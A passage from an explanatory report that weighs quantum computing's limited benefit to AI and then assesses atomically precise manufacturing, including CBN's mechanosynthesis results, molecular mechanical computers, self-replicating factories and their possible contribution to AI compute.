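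The result offers little speedup for AI. The quantum computer has to process every sample, so its running time grows at least in proportion to N. A classical computer with enough memory to store the data takes about as many steps, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may finish sooner because its gates are faster. They prove a large quantum advantage in time when the data keeps changing, but only over classical computers that are short of memory. At 10^4 operations per second, loading 10^13 tokens at one operation each would take 32 years, although many of the operations could in principle run in parallel.

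Developers of language models can easily store that data, since 10^13 tokens at four bytes each take up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. They are short of the high-bandwidth memory that holds a model's parameters while it runs. Training already reads data in batches, so the memory savings in these theorems would help only if they extended to the parameters of a deep network. The theorems cover a linear classifier, a much simpler model that adds up weighted features. Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, Zhao's own account of the work, says the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for large language models.

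Zhao suggests particle physics as a better use, because detectors at the Large Hadron Collider produce petabytes an hour and physicists have to discard nearly all of it. But a quantum computer running 10^4 logical operations per second would have to take in about 28 megabytes per operation to keep up with even one petabyte an hour.

### Replies and follow-up work

In *Quantum Computers Could Revolutionize AI*, Hagar accepts the mathematics but objects to the publicity around it. Hagar points out that the result is a form of compression with no gain in speed, that every experiment was a simulation on classical chips, and that 60 logical qubits could require hundreds of thousands of physical ones. Zhao and colleagues' extrapolation to machines with hundreds of logical qubits also leaves out running time.

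Markidis (2026) tried to adapt the method to existing machines in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*. The method needs a computer that can accept new data during a calculation while preserving its quantum state, but most current systems accept a finished program and return results afterwards. Markidis therefore wrote an offline version, in which a classical computer collects the samples and turns them into a circuit in advance. This version loses the proven memory saving because the circuit has to store the information from the samples.

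In one encouraging test on 32 artificial DNA sequences from four families, the simulated method matched a sequence to its family 99% of the time using 8,192 samples, about half the number of short fragments in the data. The method can therefore give a useful answer with far fewer samples than it needs for an accurate sketch of the data.

But the circuits were far too long. In a smaller test with a 512-entry table, 1,024 samples needed over a million two-qubit gates, about 1,000 per sample. Merging repeated samples cut the total to 398,000, still more than 250 times the size of the largest circuit that Helios completed in the benchmark by Proctor and colleagues. Better compilation should reduce the gate count, but Markidis concludes that neither version is practical on current machines.

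Theorists have continued to extend the idea. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) uses similar rotations for data that arrives in random order. Requests for answers can come at any time, so the computer must always have a state ready. *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (2026) applies the method to properties of networks. Aaronson's *Quantum Information Supremacy* describes an experiment in which 12 qubits on a Quantinuum machine solved a task that provably needs at least 62 bits of classical memory. The experiment confirms that qubits can save memory in practice, but 62 bits is less than eight bytes, and the researchers designed the task to show this saving.

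### Proofs about transformers and diffusion models

In *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026), Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues at IBM prove that very short quantum circuits can do two tasks that restricted versions of language models cannot.

The first task is for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It resembles following a chain of references, where each entry gives the position to look up in the next list. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this only if its width, a measure of how much information passes between layers, grows as a power of the input's length. The quantum circuit's depth grows far more slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the length.

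For diffusion language models, which start from blanks and fill in several at a time, the task is to produce random strings of bits in which every block contains an even number of 1s. A diffusion model chooses the bits in each round independently, so it can't coordinate them. It could leave one bit in each block until last, but then it would have to compute whether the other bits contain an odd or even number of 1s, and the proof limits it to shallow circuits, which can't do that. A quantum circuit can coordinate the bits through entanglement.

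An ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily, so the proofs show no advantage over classical computing in general. They apply only to transformers that write out no intermediate reasoning and to diffusion models that write out very little. Leading language models write out a great deal of intermediate reasoning, and Arunachalam and colleagues say the tasks may well be easy for models that write out a reasonable amount. They describe the separations as "entirely theoretical". The proofs don't cover how much compute it takes to train a model, so they give developers no reason to expect quantum hardware to make training cheaper.

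## How to judge progress in atom-by-atom manufacturing and nanorobots

Some researchers handle single atoms to build things, rather than to calculate with them as some quantum computers do. A designer who could choose the position of every atom might make computer parts much smaller than any chip factory can, or manufacture them in a completely different way. The structures made so far are tiny, and journalists often confuse them with other work that has the same name.

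### Four meanings of nanotechnology

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the term "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s for machines that build objects by positioning reactive molecules. Other scientists soon used it for almost anything with parts measured in nanometres, and Drexler renamed the original goal "molecular manufacturing". The word now covers at least four kinds of work:

- Materials with nanoscale structure. Jain (2026), in *A Carbon Layer Just 0.8 Nanometers Thick Could Help Chips Keep Shrinking*, describes an insulating film that resists the spread of copper from a chip's wires. The film grows over a whole surface at once, and nobody chooses where each atom goes.
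- Self-assembled molecules, which fold or join into a planned shape by themselves, usually in a liquid.
- Nanorobots, machines of roughly molecular size that move, sense or handle matter under control.
- Atomically precise manufacturing, which means making objects with every atom in a chosen position and bonded as planned.

Success in one of these fields is weak evidence of progress in the others. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) lists folded DNA, artificial molecular machines and the manipulation of single atoms among the scientific foundations for Drexler's vision, but still calls the molecular factory a long-term goal. Company names can also mislead. The startup Atomic Machines makes micro-machines (Popa, 2026, *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch*), and a micrometre is several thousand atoms wide.

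It also helps to check whether the device has been built. *Gold-Silver Tracks Steer Nanovehicles Along Defined Paths* (Jain, 2026) describes molecular "nanocars" that follow gold tracks at temperatures from 75 to 600 K, but both the cars and the tracks were simulated on a computer.

### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

Drexler first described the idea in 1981 (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). Small mechanical arms would hold molecular tools. Heat makes the atoms in a typical structure vibrate, but only by a modest fraction of the distance between them, so an arm could place a tool with atomic precision. Using such tools to form or break chosen bonds is called mechanosynthesis. In the factory that Drexler later designed on paper, conveyors bring in small molecules, the smallest arms press them into place so that they bond, and larger arms join the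 resulting parts into bigger ones.

In the 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, answered that such robots would never exist. His first objection, the "fat fingers" problem, was that a reaction involves five to fifteen atoms in a space about a nanometre across, and a machine would need a separate arm to control each one. The arms are also made of atoms, so they wouldn't all fit. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom would bond to the arm carrying it and often couldn't be released in the right place.

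Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers (Baum, 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*). The atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place, so an arm has to position only the molecule. Freitas and Merkle add that many reactions involve just two reactants, one of which can sit on a surface while a single tip carries the other. Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee did this in 1999, when they bonded a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom. Avoiding stickiness requires choosing bonds so that, as the tip pulls away, its bond to the cargo breaks before the cargo's bond to the surface does.

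Smalley's later letters raised a better objection. Drexler had compared the proposed machines to enzymes and to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, but both work in water and can't make silicon or steel. Drexler answered that chemists already make diamond, metals and semiconductors without enzymes, and that a machine can prevent most side reactions by keeping other molecules out of reach. Citing calculations in the 1992 book *Nanosystems*, Drexler predicted a million reactions per second with the reliability of a computer's switches. In the last letter of the exchange, Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. Smalley expected the list of reactions that work reliably to be "very, very short".

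Experiments have since settled the narrowest part of the dispute in Drexler's favour. In a vacuum, a single designed tool can add or remove a chosen piece of matter at a chosen spot, without extra fingers. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* concludes that Smalley's two problems were "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions". Biostasis has a stake in the answer, because it hopes molecular machines will one day repair people frozen after death, but the conclusion is fair for the few reactions researchers have tried. The length of Smalley's list is still unknown, and no experiment yet bears on whether a whole molecular factory could work.

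### Turning the microscope upside down

The strongest evidence comes from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the company began as Nanofactory Corporation, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017. Freitas and Merkle co-authored its three main papers.

CBN uses a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM). An ordinary STM moves a sharp metal tip about a nanometre above a surface. A voltage makes electrons cross the gap, and the current falls so steeply with distance that it reveals single atoms. Physicists have used such tips to move atoms since 1989. But the result depends on the last few atoms of the tip, and the operator usually doesn't know how they are arranged.

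Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* by making the probe blunt and the surface sharp. They scattered tall molecules over flat silicon and moved a silicon probe above them. Five minutes at 1,200 °C had left the probe's end a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across. Each molecule is much sharper than the probe, so it acts as the tip, and the microscope produces an image of the probe's flat end, which is also where the building is done.

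Each molecule is also a tool. It has a rigid cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom, three legs that attach to the silicon, and a head of two carbon atoms capped with iodine. Chemists made all the tools to the same design, so the operator knows what each one is made of. Some land in the wrong position, but they look different in the image, so the operator can avoid them. Moving the probe to another molecule is like changing the tip of an ordinary STM, except that the new tool can immediately inspect or alter the same spot.

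The first test removed hydrogen from the probe. The team used a voltage to strip the iodine from a tool, which left a highly reactive carbon atom at the top, and lined up that carbon with a hydrogen atom on the probe. Then they set the voltage to zero and moved the two together. From further away, the hydrogen would need about 1.2 electronvolts (eV) to jump across, far more than heat can supply at 4.4 K (about −269 °C). As the gap closes, this energy barrier falls to zero. The hydrogen moved to the tool in 27 of 28 trials. The experiments took place in a vacuum of less than a trillionth of atmospheric pressure, because stray gas molecules would react with the bare silicon.

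### Placing carbon

In May 2026 Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported adding atoms as well as removing them. The building site was silicon coated with hydrogen, and each placement took five steps:

1. Voltage pulses removed two hydrogen atoms, leaving a reactive silicon atom on each side of a trough in the surface.
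2. Away from the site, a higher voltage stripped the iodine from a tool.
3. With the voltage at zero, the operator brought the tool and the site together and pulled them apart again. Each attempt went 50 picometres deeper than the last, less than half the length of a carbon pair, and the microscope took an image after each one.
4. At the right depth, the tool's outer carbon atom bonded to the silicon. When the operator pulled back, the bond between the carbon pair and the tool broke, and the pair's free end bonded to the silicon on the other side of the trough.
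5. A fresh tool took a close-up image of the result.

The team then aimed new tools at carbon pairs already on the surface. This produced chains of four carbon atoms, a structure nobody had reported on silicon before. In one case, four consecutive placements made two such chains side by side.

| Placement | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
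| Second pair, next to it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extending one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extending the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the sequence without a failure. In the most common identified failure, which occurred in 9 of 351 attempts, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site instead of leaving its carbon. The largest pattern was an X made of 18 carbon atoms in nine separate pairs. Finished pairs stayed in place for days to weeks.

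It is not clear why the method works so well. Cowie and colleagues calculated that breaking the carbon's bond to the tool takes 5.200 eV and breaking its new bond to the surface takes 5.139 eV. Based on those figures alone, the carbon should have stayed on the tool slightly more often than not, but it nearly always came off. The difference is too small to predict the outcome reliably, so chemists may have to find many of the reactions for Smalley's list by trial and error.

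Preparing the site turned out to matter as much as the tool. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, where no hydrogen coating limits what can react. The tool left its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%) and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Smalley had predicted that most pushes would give the wrong reaction, and on this surface he was nearly right.

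The team then redesigned the tool to favour removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and in all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Blue and colleagues call this perfect selectivity, but a tool that failed nearly 2% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 163 times in a row. They used the new tool to remove about ten atoms in an L shape. In another test, they noticed a stray silicon atom on the surface and removed it, which was a first simple case of error correction.

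This work is still a long way from manufacturing. Each tool places its carbon once, and CBN has not shown that it can reload one. The longest carbon chain built this way has four atoms, so nobody has made a solid block of diamond with this method, let alone a gear or an arm. The carbon experiments used voltage to clear the hydrogen, though the 2025 paper shows that a tool could do this mechanically. Every author works or used to work for CBN, which treats the underlying data as its intellectual property, and no outside laboratory has reported repeating the experiments.

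There is also some doubt about what the images show. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) describes a relevant case from atomic force microscopy, a related technique. In 2013 a widely cited paper presented lines in its images as hydrogen bonds between molecules, and the Nottingham group behind the review saw similar lines in its own data. Other physicists then showed that small movements of the atom or molecule at the probe's tip could produce such lines.

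CBN has several kinds of evidence for its carbon pairs. The images match simulations, and the tool's imaging changes consistently after it loses its carbon. CBN researchers also made what appears to be the same structure by another route, described in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026). The identification is probably right, but a test by an independent group would be stronger evidence than another simulation.

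### DNA machines, molecular motors and very small robots

Self-assembly can make huge numbers of copies without anyone steering the process, which CBN's method is bad at. In DNA origami, a couple of hundred short strands bind to chosen parts of a long DNA strand and fold it into a planned shape. This happens in salty water, and a milligram of the product contains about 10^14 copies. But DNA is flexible, it positions attached parts only to within a few nanometres, and it can't form the strong, dense network of bonds found in silicon or diamond.

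Machines made of DNA can already do simple tasks. In 2022 a team in Munich built a DNA-origami motor that is driven by an alternating electric field and rotates up to 250 times a minute. In 2025 Laura Na Liu's group in Stuttgart used DNA-origami rafts to deform artificial cells and open channels in their membranes wide enough for proteins to pass through. The rafts do this by changing shape in response to a chemical signal.

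The same year, Takanori Harashima and colleagues in Japan improved a motor made from a gold particle about 100 nm wide and coated with DNA. It moves over a surface covered in RNA while an enzyme destroys the RNA the motor has just used, which stops the motor from going back. It travelled about 3 micrometres at 30 nm per second, a speed at which it would need nine hours to cross a millimetre. This performance is comparable to that of some motor proteins in living cells.

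Synthetic molecular motors are smaller still, at around a nanometre. In 2025 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built such motors into a gel. A chemical fuel kept them turning in one direction, which twisted the gel's polymer chains around each other until the gel shrank to about 70% of its original volume. Fuel of the opposite handedness made them turn the other way, and the gel expanded again. The experiment showed that artificial motors can do work against a load, but only in large numbers, since nobody can direct an individual motor to a particular place.

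The most capable small robots are much larger. In December 2025 engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described a swimming robot that measures about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, making it about 3,000 times as long as Harashima's gold particle is wide. Built using chip-manufacturing methods, it carries a processor, a temperature sensor and solar cells. It runs on about 75 billionths of a watt and moves at up to one body length per second. It can measure temperature to within about a third of a degree and report the result by the way it moves.

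Some robots of this kind have nanoscale parts. ASME's *Where are the Nanobots?* describes silicon robots with legs 10 nm thick, thin enough to bend repeatedly without a hinge. In general, though, programmable robots are far too big to handle single molecules, and molecule-sized machines can't yet follow a program of any length.

### The numbers to watch

Atomically precise manufacturing needs speed, accuracy and variety together, so a record in one can hide a lack of progress in the others. This table compares CBN's published results with what Drexler proposed.

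| Measure | CBN, 2025–26 | Drexler's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Placements per second, per tool | Not published | About a million |
| Error rate | 3–16% when placing carbon | Like that of a computer's switches |
| Range of reactions | Removing hydrogen or silicon, adding carbon pairs | Enough for diamond, metals and semiconductors |
| Working temperature | 4 K, or 77 K for removing silicon | Room temperature |
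| Tools working in parallel | One | Very many |

The range of reactions is growing slowly. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) describes an earlier CBN tool that carries a single carbon atom with two hydrogens. Biostasis reports that CBN is now working on carbon pairs with hydrogen attached. If only one end of the pair carries hydrogen, the operator has to control which way the pair faces as well as where it goes.

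Working temperature affects reliability as well as the cost of cooling. At room temperature, loose atoms move around on a silicon surface and tools vibrate more, so a reaction that is reliable at 4 K may not be at 300 K. The result at 77 K is encouraging, but it covers only the removal of silicon.

**Errors.** Suppose that every placement succeeded 97% of the time, the best rate in CBN's carbon experiments. The chance that 100 placements would all succeed without any repair is:

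0.97^100 ≈ 0.048, or about 5%

A million placements would have an even chance of containing no mistakes only if the failure rate were about seven in ten million or lower. Repair makes the task much easier. If the operator could find and undo 99 of every 100 failures, only 0.03% of placements would stay wrong, and a structure of 100 placements would come out perfect 97% of the time. CBN's microscope is well suited to finding errors because a fresh tool can inspect each result, but inspection takes time. Undoing a mistake also requires a reaction that removes whatever the mistake left behind. Some products could work with a few atoms out of place, as ordinary chips do.

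**Throughput.** A milligram of carbon contains 5.0 × 10^19 atoms, or 2.5 × 10^19 pairs. If one tool placed a pair every second:

2.5 × 10^19 seconds ÷ 3.16 × 10^7 seconds per year ≈ 8 × 10^11 years

That is nearly 60 times the age of the universe. CBN's procedure is also likely to be far slower than one placement per second, because each pair requires several images and a new tool. At an assumed ten minutes per placement, the milligram would take 600 times as long. Even adding a single carbon pair to each of the 80 billion transistors on one H100 would take 2,500 years at one per second.

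Automation could remove some of the delay. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have built an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. Smaller equipment would help more. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* explains that assembly time is roughly proportional to the size of the assembling machine, since a smaller arm moving at the same speed travels less distance. CBN's probe chip is 3 mm wide. An arm 100 nm long would be 30,000 times smaller, and so perhaps 30,000 times as fast, but nobody can build one yet.

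Speed alone would still not be enough. At Drexler's million placements per second, a single tool would need 800,000 years to build the milligram. In the excerpts from his article that Finney (2001) posted to a mailing list, Smalley imagined a robot that placed up to a billion atoms per second, but even that robot would take 1,600 years. To finish in a day at a million placements per second, a factory would need about 290 million tools working in parallel, each supplied with material and aligned to within a fraction of an atom's width. Drexler planned for molecular factories to build more factories, which would multiply the number of tools without anyone making each one by hand.

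## What molecular machines could add to computing power

Factories that work with single molecules could add computing power in two ways. They could make computers that perform more operations per joule, and they could make computers, solar cells and more factories much faster than industry does now. Both are needed, because a far better processor adds little while only a few exist, and there would soon be too little electricity to run an unlimited supply of cheap chips if they were no more efficient than today's.

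### Drexler's rod logic

Drexler worked out both routes in detail in a 1991 doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*. The computer in Drexler's design calculates mechanically, without electronics, using stiff rods about 1 nm wide that carry small knobs and slide back and forth in a solid housing. Where two rods cross at right angles, the position of one determines whether its knob blocks the other.

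Designers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Rods could form such a gate like this:

1. Two input rods cross the path of an output rod. Each slides forward for a 1 and stays back for a 0.
2. A rod that stays back leaves its knob in the output rod's way. A rod that slides forward takes its knob out of the way.
3. The clock, a regular mechanical drive, pulls on the output rod.
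4. The output rod moves only if both inputs are 1. Counting a moved rod as 0 and a blocked rod as 1 gives a NAND gate.

*Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives figures for a complete computer of this kind, with a million gates and 10,000 one-bit registers in a cube 400 nm wide. It would run at about 1 GHz, perform about 10^9 operations per second and draw 60 nanowatts:

6 × 10^-8 watts ÷ 10^9 operations per second = 6 × 10^-17 joules per operation

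New Carlisle uses about 13,000 times as much energy for an 8-bit operation as Drexler's figure. The ratio is rough because an operation on a simple general-purpose processor is not the same as an 8-bit multiplication. Drexler's figure is also about 14 times better than the estimated ceiling for present transistors.

Friction accounts for only part of the 60 nanowatts. A gate dissipates 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, less than a two-hundredth of the Landauer limit, which doesn't apply because the gate erases nothing. Resetting a register does erase a bit, and if all 10,000 registers reset in every cycle, the Landauer limit alone would require 29 nanowatts, about half the total. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Ralph Merkle has suggested that nearly reversible logic could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold, but with a slower clock.

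A push travels along a diamond rod at the speed of sound, about 10 km per second, and electronic signals can be about 10,000 times faster. But heat and wiring already keep chips far below the speed their transistors could reach, and the H100 runs at just under 2 GHz. Matching the H100's theoretical computing speed would take two million of Drexler's computers. Packed together, they would be 0.05 mm wide and draw 0.12 watts, compared with the H100's 700 watts.

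Heat would prevent anyone from packing many more of them together. A solid cubic centimetre of these computers would give off about a megawatt, and Drexler would cool them with fluid moving through branching channels at nearly the speed of sound. Spreading the computers out would be simpler, since they take up so little space. Memory is a bigger gap in the comparison. Ten thousand registers hold 1.25 kilobytes, and the 60 nanowatts don't include the power needed to fetch a large model's parameters from elsewhere.

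### A computer made of links and hinges

Merkle, Freitas and colleagues removed the sliding parts in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018). Their design needs only stiff bars (links) and hinges (rotary joints).

The basic unit is a parallelogram. Two parallel bars of equal length stand on hinges on a fixed base, and a crossbar joins their tops. The frame can stand upright for 0 or lean for 1. A "lock" connects two such frames with another bar of the same length, so that either frame can lean, but not both at once. When one leans, the connecting bar tilts and is no longer parallel to the other frame's bars, which jams that frame.

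The other unit, a "balance", is a bar with hinges at both ends and in the middle. An input moves one of two locks, which jams one end of the balance. The clock then pushes the middle, so the free end moves and carries the result to the next stage. In a NAND gate, the two inputs set several locks, which steer the clock's push to one of two output bars, one for 0 and the other for 1.

Merkle and colleagues based their energy estimate on *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (2017), in which Hogg, Moses and Allis estimated friction from the random thermal motion of simulated joints. At 100 MHz, turning one joint by about a radian would dissipate 2.4 × 10^-27 joules. A whole lock would dissipate about ten times as much, or about a hundred-thousandth of the Landauer limit. Erasing one bit would therefore dissipate as much energy as operating about 100,000 locks, so the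 design saves this much energy only if almost the whole computation is reversible. Merkle and colleagues include a reversible gate to make this possible.

The friction figure leaves out what is probably a larger cost. Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022), in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, point out that parts in earlier mechanical designs start and stop in every clock cycle, and that the machine has to recover their energy of motion. Merkle and colleagues give a deliberately cautious example in which half of a lock's mass moves at up to 6.28 metres per second:

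½ × 9 × 10^-22 kg × (6.28 m/s)² ≈ 1.8 × 10^-20 joules

That is about 700,000 times the energy lost to friction. Seet and colleagues report that tiny beams vibrating in a vacuum lose between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of their energy per radian. Even at the lower rate, a lock would lose about 70 times as much energy this way as to friction. The total would still be less than a thousandth of the Landauer limit, so the objection weakens the claim but doesn't refute it.

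Seet and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating gates so light that their motion adds little to the existing thermal jostling. A single NAND gate made no errors in 120,000 runs at room temperature. But when the team linked gates directly, 4.6% of runs failed with two gates and 12.9% with three, because the linkage was springy and each gate acted before its input had settled. The team reduced the errors by letting each level finish before the next one started, and ran a half-adder, which adds two bits, this way. But this method requires a separate external control for each level, and the circuit can handle only one calculation at a time.

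One remedy is to feed in new inputs before the old ones have left the circuit, as ordinary processors do. Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2023), in *Pipelined information flow in molecular mechanical circuits leads to increased error*, found that this raised both the error rate and energy use. They also found that the extra energy use did not seem to vanish at low speed. They recovered the efficiency by redesigning the gates and imposing reversibility artificially. A real machine would need to store past inputs to do the same.

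Nobody has built a molecular version of any of these computers. The partial gate that Merkle and colleagues drew has 120,695 atoms, whereas CBN's largest carbon pattern has 18. The friction simulations covered only a small piece of the drawn structure, and the beads in Seet and colleagues' model don't correspond to particular molecules.

Molecular factories could also make electronics. Merkle, Freitas and Allis (2025), in *Design of a molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)*, describe a transistor made of 7,694 carbon and hydrogen atoms. They say a computer the size of a sugar cube, with 10^18 of these transistors, could perform 10^25 switching operations per second on 10 watts. That allows only 10^-24 joules per switch. Moving a single electron across one volt takes 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, so the circuit would have to recover more than 99.999% of even that energy, compared with the 29% that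 Vaire's test adder saves.

| Computer | Switching rate | Energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Just under 2 GHz | 4 × 10^-13 J per 8-bit operation | Rated performance of a chip in use |
| Rod logic | 1 GHz | 6 × 10^-17 J per operation | Calculation |
| Links and joints | 100 MHz | 2 × 10^-26 J per lock, friction only | Simulation of part of a joint |
| Molecular transistor | 10 MHz on average | 10^-24 J per switch | Calculation |

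The energies in the last two rows look better than they are, because one arithmetic operation takes hundreds or thousands of switches or lock movements. Those two designs are also slow, so like reversible electronics they would need much more hardware to do the same work, though this would matter little if hardware were almost free.

### Machines that make more machines

A chip factory can't build another chip factory, but a molecular factory might make copies of itself as well as chips, because its tools, arms and frame could consist of the same materials as its products. *What is a Nanofactory?*, by the Nanofactory Collaboration, describes a machine, possibly small enough to fit on a desk, that would turn natural gas, propane or acetylene into diamond-like products, including computers. Freitas and Merkle started the collaboration, which is a loose group of researchers.

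Suppose one tool makes a second, the two make two more, and so on. Placing a milligram of carbon in one second, at one pair of atoms per tool, takes 2.5 × 10^19 tools:

log₂(2.5 × 10^19) ≈ 64 doublings

At Drexler's million placements per second, each tool does more and about 44 doublings are enough.

The time per doubling matters far more than the number of doublings. If a complete tool, including its arm, controls and share of the frame, contains a billion carbon atoms, or 500 million pairs, it needs 16 years to make a copy at one pair per second, and 64 doublings take a thousand years. At a million pairs per second, a copy takes 500 seconds and 44 doublings take about six hours. Estimates of how quickly molecular factories would spread therefore depend mostly on placement speed, which CBN has not published.

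*Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* (Freitas, 2006) assumes a slower machine that weighs 10 kg and makes 1 kg of products an hour. It could make its own weight in ten hours, so one factory could become a million in 20 doublings, or a little over eight days. No experiment supports these assumptions yet.

**Heat.** Freitas and Merkle estimate that placing each carbon atom dissipates at least 1.1 × 10^-18 joules. Placing a kilogram of carbon would therefore release at least 56 megajoules of heat, or about 15 kilowatt-hours. Freitas's desktop factory would give off 15 kW, about as much as ten electric heaters. A machine that copied itself in 500 seconds would have to shed 110 kW per kilogram of its own mass, so cooling could well slow it down.

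The same figure limits how fast a system can grow on power from its own solar panels. A square metre of panel in Texas, at 22% efficiency, produces about 44 watts on average. If it weighs 1 kg, it takes about two weeks to collect the energy needed to make another, even if nothing else uses any power.

Carbon is cheap and plentiful, but delivering it as feedstock is difficult because every tool needs a constant supply of pure molecules, each held in a known position. CBN has not yet shown that it can reload even one tool. Useful products may also need small amounts of oxygen, nitrogen or silicon, and each element would need its own tools and reactions.

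At CBN's best success rate of 97%, a copy with 500 million placements would contain 15 million failures. Repairing 99 out of 100 would still leave 150,000. Not every copy has to work, though. If half are faulty, the number of working machines grows by half in each round instead of doubling, and reaching the same total takes 110 rounds instead of 64. This requires finding the faulty copies before they start building.

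**Control.** One stream of instructions can control any number of tools if they all make the same part at the same time. But a tool that makes a mistake then needs different instructions from the others. The more often tools fail, the more sensing and computing each one needs, which makes it larger and slower to copy.

Living cells show that molecular machines can do all this in some form. An *E. coli* bacterium can divide about every 20 minutes on sugar and a few minerals. In principle, 64 doublings would turn one cell into about 18 tonnes of bacteria in 21 hours. In practice, the food runs out first, and a factory's growth would end in much the same way.

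Cells are much weaker evidence for the kind of factory Drexler proposed. As Smalley objected, their machinery works in water and can't make silicon or steel. Evolution may also have needed hundreds of millions of years to produce the first cell that could copy all its own parts. A reader commenting on *the industrial explosion* on the forum LessWrong argues that engineered organisms are likely to come before proper nanotechnology, since fruit flies can already double their mass every one to three days. This is speculation, but it is based on replicators that exist.

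### From molecular factories to AI compute

The argument that molecular manufacturing would multiply AI compute needs four premises:

1. Molecular tools can make the parts.
2. The factories can copy themselves, or people can make them cheaply in some other way.
3. The factories can build complete, working computers.
4. Power and cooling can keep up.

A 2008 IEEE Spectrum article by the physicist Richard Jones challenged the idea of making such parts. One disputed difficulty was that surfaces stick together at this scale. Freitas and Merkle replied in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008) that several of Jones's points were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". They had some grounds for saying so, because in 2007 the collaboration had completed calculations on 65 reaction sequences and nine tools that together could make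 diamond, graphene and the tools themselves. The calculations included the reactions that reload the tools. CBN's experiments have since supported Freitas and Merkle on single placements, but chemists would still have to test the 65 sequences in the laboratory.

A factory can't copy itself unaided if there is even one part it can't make, such as a pump or a valve. Ordinary industry could supply the missing parts, but then the factories would multiply only as fast as those parts were delivered. Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) avoids the need for each tool to copy itself independently by having many small fabricators work in parallel inside one machine under shared control. Phoenix argued that this was within reach of existing engineering, given a first working fabricator. The paper leaves open how to build that first fabricator, which is probably the hardest step.

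Seet and colleagues' half-adder contains three gates, while a processor needs millions, plus memory, a clock and connections to the outside world. Supporters can reply that instead of mechanical computers, the factories could make smaller and more perfect versions of familiar electronics, which engineers already know how to design. This seems largely right, but ordinary chips will improve too. If their efficiency keeps rising by 35% a year, they will be about 90 times more efficient in fifteen years, and rod logic's 13,000-fold advantage would shrink to about 140-fold.

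Data centres already wait years for electricity, but more efficient computers would get around much of this problem. On Drexler's figures, 100 GW would run about 170 kg of rod-logic computers, which would do 13,000 times as much calculation as New Carlisle's chips could with the same power. Freitas's proposed desktop factory could make them in a week if it were built. But if such factories made only cheap copies of today's chips, compute could grow no faster than the power supply. The factories might also make solar panels, but those would still need land, permits and connections.

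All four premises have to hold. Someone who gives each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument a 24% chance.

### How forecasters use the idea

Forethought, which published its first analysis of an "industrial explosion" in 2025, treats molecular manufacturing as the last stage of that process. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines build more machines, and finally manufacturing becomes atomically precise. They discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week and the limits that natural resources would set.

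An industrial explosion could therefore begin without any molecular factories, and evidence that they are infeasible would only make its final, fastest phase less likely. Weekly doubling would be difficult even in that phase, because the solar panel in the example above takes two weeks to generate the energy needed to make it. Cutting this to one week would require panels half as heavy or another source of power.

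The US National Academies reviewed the field in 2006 at the request of Congress. According to Nanofactory Collaboration, which quotes the review at length, the committee thought that simple self-assembly was unlikely to produce complex objects in large quantities. It also concluded that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speed or efficiency of more elaborate molecular manufacturing, because it knew of no verifiable experiments on which to base a prediction, and it recommended doing some. Twenty years later, CBN has supplied error rates for a few reactions, but nobody has yet measured the speed or efficiency of a machine that makes anything useful.

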